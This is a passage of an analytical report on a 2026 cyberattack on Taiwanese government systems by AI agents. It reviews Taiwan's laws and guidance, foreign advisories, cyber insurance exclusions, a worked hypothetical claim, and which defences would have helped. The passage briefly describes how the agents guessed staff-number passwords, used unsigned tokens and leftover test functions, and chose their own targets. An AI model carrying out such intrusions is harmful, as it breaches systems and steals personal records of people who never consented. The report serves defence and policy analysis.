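Taiwan's main cyber security law, the Cyber Security Management Act, requires government agencies and designated operators of critical infrastructure to maintain security plans and report incidents. MODA's *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (December 2025)* (2025) records that the amended act took effect on 1 December 2025, seven months before the attack. The ministry then issued rules for reviewing products that endanger national cyber security. Those rules could keep a risky router out of a government office, but they would not obviously prevent attacks that use guessed passwords or unsigned tokens.

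The legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January. It sets general aims for AI in Taiwan, including safe use and the protection of rights. Under this law, the ministry drew up a framework for classifying the risks of AI systems and sent it to other government bodies on 7 July, three days after the operation ended. The law can guide how a Taiwanese hospital or bank uses AI, but it gives the government little power over an attacker abroad.

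*Implementing President Lai's Three Major Cybersecurity Strategies* (2026), a MODA press release of 16 July, states that the ministry was "actively promoting" a further amendment to the cyber security law. The ministry's monitoring units sent their first alert four days later, and the release does not mention an attack, so it is not evidence that the attack prompted the amendment.

The Taipei Times cited the attack in its August editorial, which called for stronger legislation, closer monitoring of weaknesses, backup systems and several layers of defence. The newspaper also urged Taiwan to share intelligence on AI attacks with friendly countries as the attacks happen.

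### What Taiwan did after the attack

The ministry said that, in response to the attack, the government had "established protective guidelines" and strengthened monitoring across agencies to block attacks earlier, according to Blanchard and Satter. They do not say what the guidelines require.

The most specific published instructions are in the security notice that a university reposted on 31 August. It gave agencies one month to deal with three groups of systems, including any in the cloud:

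- **Unused systems and websites.** Agencies had to shut them down.
- **Test, backup and "jump" systems.** A jump system is a computer that staff log in to first in order to reach others. Agencies had to move any that did not belong on the public internet to an internal network.
- **Old equipment that can no longer receive updates.** Agencies that still needed it had to put it on a separate part of the network, take similar precautions or set a date for replacing it.

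The notice does not name the July attack. It may be part of the guidelines the ministry announced on 13 August, or it may be a separate measure.

The notice lists whole systems, so it does not address some of the July weaknesses. An agency could take every test server offline and still have a forgotten test function in a working service. The notice also does not mention passwords, unsigned tokens or databases that anyone can query.

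In October, the National Institute of Cyber Security announced a plan to use "AI against AI". *以AI對抗AI！資安院建構「快、廣、深」的國家資安防護體系* (謝, 2026) reports that the institute is developing agents to connect evidence from decoy systems, network traffic and malicious emails. It also plans one platform that searches for flaws automatically and another that runs simulated attacks. The simulation platform could be especially useful against an attack like July's, because it could try a staff number as a password on the employee portal and then check which internal systems that login opened.

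Officials also began giving companies more advice. *資安署公布AI攻擊防護策略，企業資料庫與備份列重點* (林, 2026) describes recommendations of 21 October to put test sites behind a private connection, separate administrators' accounts from the ones they use for email, and practise restoring backups every quarter. The institute's head, 龔化中, advised companies with large customer databases to look for unusual access to them. On 4 November, according to 謝, the minister listed three national defence strategies: cutting unnecessary network connections, using AI in defence, and protecting the semiconductor supply chain.

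The institute's latest advice, from 3 December, comes closest to addressing the open user database. *資安院示警AI加快網攻 企業先補哪些漏洞？5項防護重點* (林, 2026) reports that the institute told developers to check a user's permission at every request for data, not only at login. The institute says it discovered AI-run scanning and attacks at the end of July, although its alerts began on 20 July. It may be referring to a later and broader set of attacks, since it lists companies as well as government agencies among the targets.

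### Guidance from other governments

Some of the foreign guidance predates the Taiwan attack. In May 2026, the American cyber security agency CISA and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Tenable, the guidance's main concerns are agents that gain too much access, faulty design or settings, unintended behaviour, fragile systems and unclear responsibility. Like Taiwan's March warning, it is for organisations that run their own agents.

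Australia gave its agencies advice that would have been more useful against the July attack. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes an advisory, also reported in May, that told agencies to fix long-neglected basics and said they did not need the most advanced AI models to defend themselves. The Taiwan attack mostly supports that view, since no one needed AI to fix the known weaknesses it exploited. Taiwan's plan for automated searches is still consistent with the advice, because an agency has to find its weaknesses before it can fix them.

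CISA published an alert on 30 November about attackers' use of AI agents. According to 商傳媒, it covers three attack frameworks, Artex, Cairn and PentAGI, which attackers had used to break into several American civilian agencies and critical infrastructure. Neither of the frameworks used in Taiwan is among them. CISA recommended familiar measures, including multi-factor authentication, minimal access for each account, faster updates and attack rehearsals, and considered these more urgent than buying new security tools.

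The FBI began a 90-day programme called Countershift the same day. The bureau's 55 field offices are to help large companies, small businesses, utilities and banks improve their basic security. By then, Switzerland had confirmed that attackers using AI agents had broken into organisations in at least two sectors, and Canada was preparing to take some public websites offline as a precaution.

Tenable predicted in August that CISA or one of its partners would probably issue more guidance on AI agents within three months. It thought the Taiwan attack would give regulators concrete evidence for action they were already considering. Britain and the United States both published guidance in November, so the forecast was about right. The timing only weakly supports Tenable's reasoning, because by then both governments also had attacks on their own organisations to respond to.

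### How cyber insurance pays

A cyber insurance policy typically covers a company's own costs, such as hiring investigators, restoring systems and replacing lost income. It can also cover claims from other people, such as customers whose data the attackers stole. The company first pays a fixed amount, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Cover for lost income usually starts only after a waiting period of several hours.

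Insurers try to judge how likely a claim is before they set a price. Hannah Hays, an underwriter at the reinsurer Munich Re, told 商傳媒's source that underwriters look at how many known flaws an organisation has fixed and how well it responds to incidents. They often find serious unrepaired weaknesses in government bodies. She blames slow purchasing rules, which keep old systems in use, and responsibility for IT split between departments. Munich Re has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a service that helps public bodies find such weaknesses, but her description fits what Dream reported in Taiwan fairly well.

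Insurers also have to consider whether many customers could claim at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 in one year is below 1 in 500. If all 1,000 customers instead depend on the same login service, and attackers have a 1% chance of breaking it each year, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer owes $1 billion in a year when they succeed.

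AI agents could make such years more likely if one operator can use the same system to attack many organisations. The July attack is limited evidence of this, because its agents worked on one government's login system and organisations connected with it. VULONE's case is closer to what an insurer would fear, since one operator gained some access in 48 operations within three weeks. The agents could look for a different weakness in each organisation, so the break-ins did not all need a shared flaw.

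### The exclusion for state-backed attacks

Insurers have long excluded war from most policies because it can cause more damage than premiums could cover. They have had difficulty applying that exclusion to hacking. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world and caused heavy losses at the drug company Merck. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military. Merck's insurers refused to pay under their property policies, but in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" did not apply.

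The insurance market Lloyd's of London requires its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that start or renew on or after 31 March 2023. The exclusion must at least apply to attacks that significantly damage a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The policy must also set out how the insurer and the policyholder will decide whether a state was responsible.

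The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, which is hard when no state has been named. A public accusation by the victim's government would be useful evidence, but MODA has not named a country. The insurer would have to rely on clues such as the language of the operators' notes, which do not show whether an operator was a government hacker, a contractor or a volunteer.

A clause that excludes only harm from AI the policyholder uses would not affect a claim for an attack by somebody else's agents. If the clause excludes any loss "arising from" AI, an insurer could try to use it against almost any modern hacking claim, and a company should ask for clearer wording before it buys the policy.

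### A worked claim

Suppose the system used in July breaks into a Taiwanese energy supplier. The company, its insurance policy and the amounts are invented. The agents steal passwords and staff records, and the company shuts down its ordering system for five days to replace every login. Its policy has a $10 million limit, a $250,000 retention and a 12-hour waiting period before it covers lost income.

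| Cost | Loss | Amount covered before the retention |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the break-in | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Replacing logins and repairing systems | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Five days of lost income at $300,000 a day | $1,500,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Notifying staff and settling their claims | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $3,000,000 | $2,850,000 |

After the retention, the insurer would owe $2.6 million. It refuses to pay, citing a clause that excludes an attack if a state, or someone acting for it, carried it out and the attack did major harm to an essential service or to national security.

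On the first condition, the insurer points to the notes in Simplified Chinese and to targets that would interest Chinese intelligence. It adds that Tenable ranks state sponsorship a close second among its explanations, and that Tenable's leading explanation includes a contractor, who may also have been working for the state.

The company replies that no government has blamed a state. Tenable's leading explanation also includes patriotic hackers, who may act without orders. VULONE's operator attacked Taiwanese government systems for money. Nearly all the evidence comes from one company, Dream, which has not released its files.

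The company might also argue that nobody ordered the attack on it, because the agents chose their own targets. This is probably its weakest argument, because someone who sends agents to look for valuable targets can expect them to find some and is responsible for the resulting attacks, much as someone who hires a burglar to rob a street is responsible for every house the burglar robs.

The company has a much stronger argument on the second condition. Its ordering system was down for five days, but the power stayed on and no other essential service stopped. The insurer could argue that the intrusions into the government and several energy companies should count as a single attack, in which case the stolen government records might amount to serious harm to national security. But the theft of about 2,500 personnel records would probably not be enough without evidence of what they revealed.

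The company should therefore win under this clause, even if the evidence of state involvement is fairly good. It could lose if the policy excluded every state-backed attack, however small, because the dispute would then depend entirely on who was responsible. It could also lose if the agents had cut power to much of Taiwan. The second condition would then be easy to prove, and a later accusation by the government could decide a very large claim.

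The insurer may have a stronger defence that is unrelated to China. Insurers often ask applicants for cyber insurance whether they use multi-factor authentication. If the energy supplier said it did, but the agents got in with only a guessed password, the insurer could argue that it had sold the policy on false information.

### Which measures would have changed the outcome in July

Most of the weaknesses had a remedy in official advice, though some of that advice came after the attack.

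| Measure | When officials recommended it | Likely effect in July |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | May | Large: would probably have protected most or all of the 85 accounts |
| Closing test interfaces | May | Large for the leftover test functions, if agencies had found them |
| Checking permission at every data request | December | Large for the open user database |
| Giving each account less access | May | Moderate: would have limited what each account could open |
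| Taking test and backup systems off the internet | August | Unclear, because the ministry may not have meant that the attackers used them |
| Faster software updates | May and June | Small |
| Offline backups | May | None for stolen data |
| Safeguards for OpenClaw users | March | None |

Multi-factor authentication would probably have helped most. Attackers can get around it by tricking someone into handing over a code, but the July agents reportedly guessed passwords without contacting staff. Rules on password length, which the government's standard computer settings include, would have been less useful because a long password that contains a staff number could still be easy to guess.

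The other routes in would still have been open. The number of records the agents copied through each route is unknown, so the theft might have been much smaller or nearly the same size. None of the Taiwanese advice described here mentions unsigned tokens specifically, although a good test of the login system would have revealed the problem.

Taiwan's larger difficulty was getting agencies to follow advice they already had. The August notice improved on the May warning by setting a deadline and requiring each agency to report the results to its own security chief. An outside check would be more reliable, since a security chief may not know about a forgotten system either. The government already hires testers to attack its websites in drills, and they could check what was still open after the deadline.
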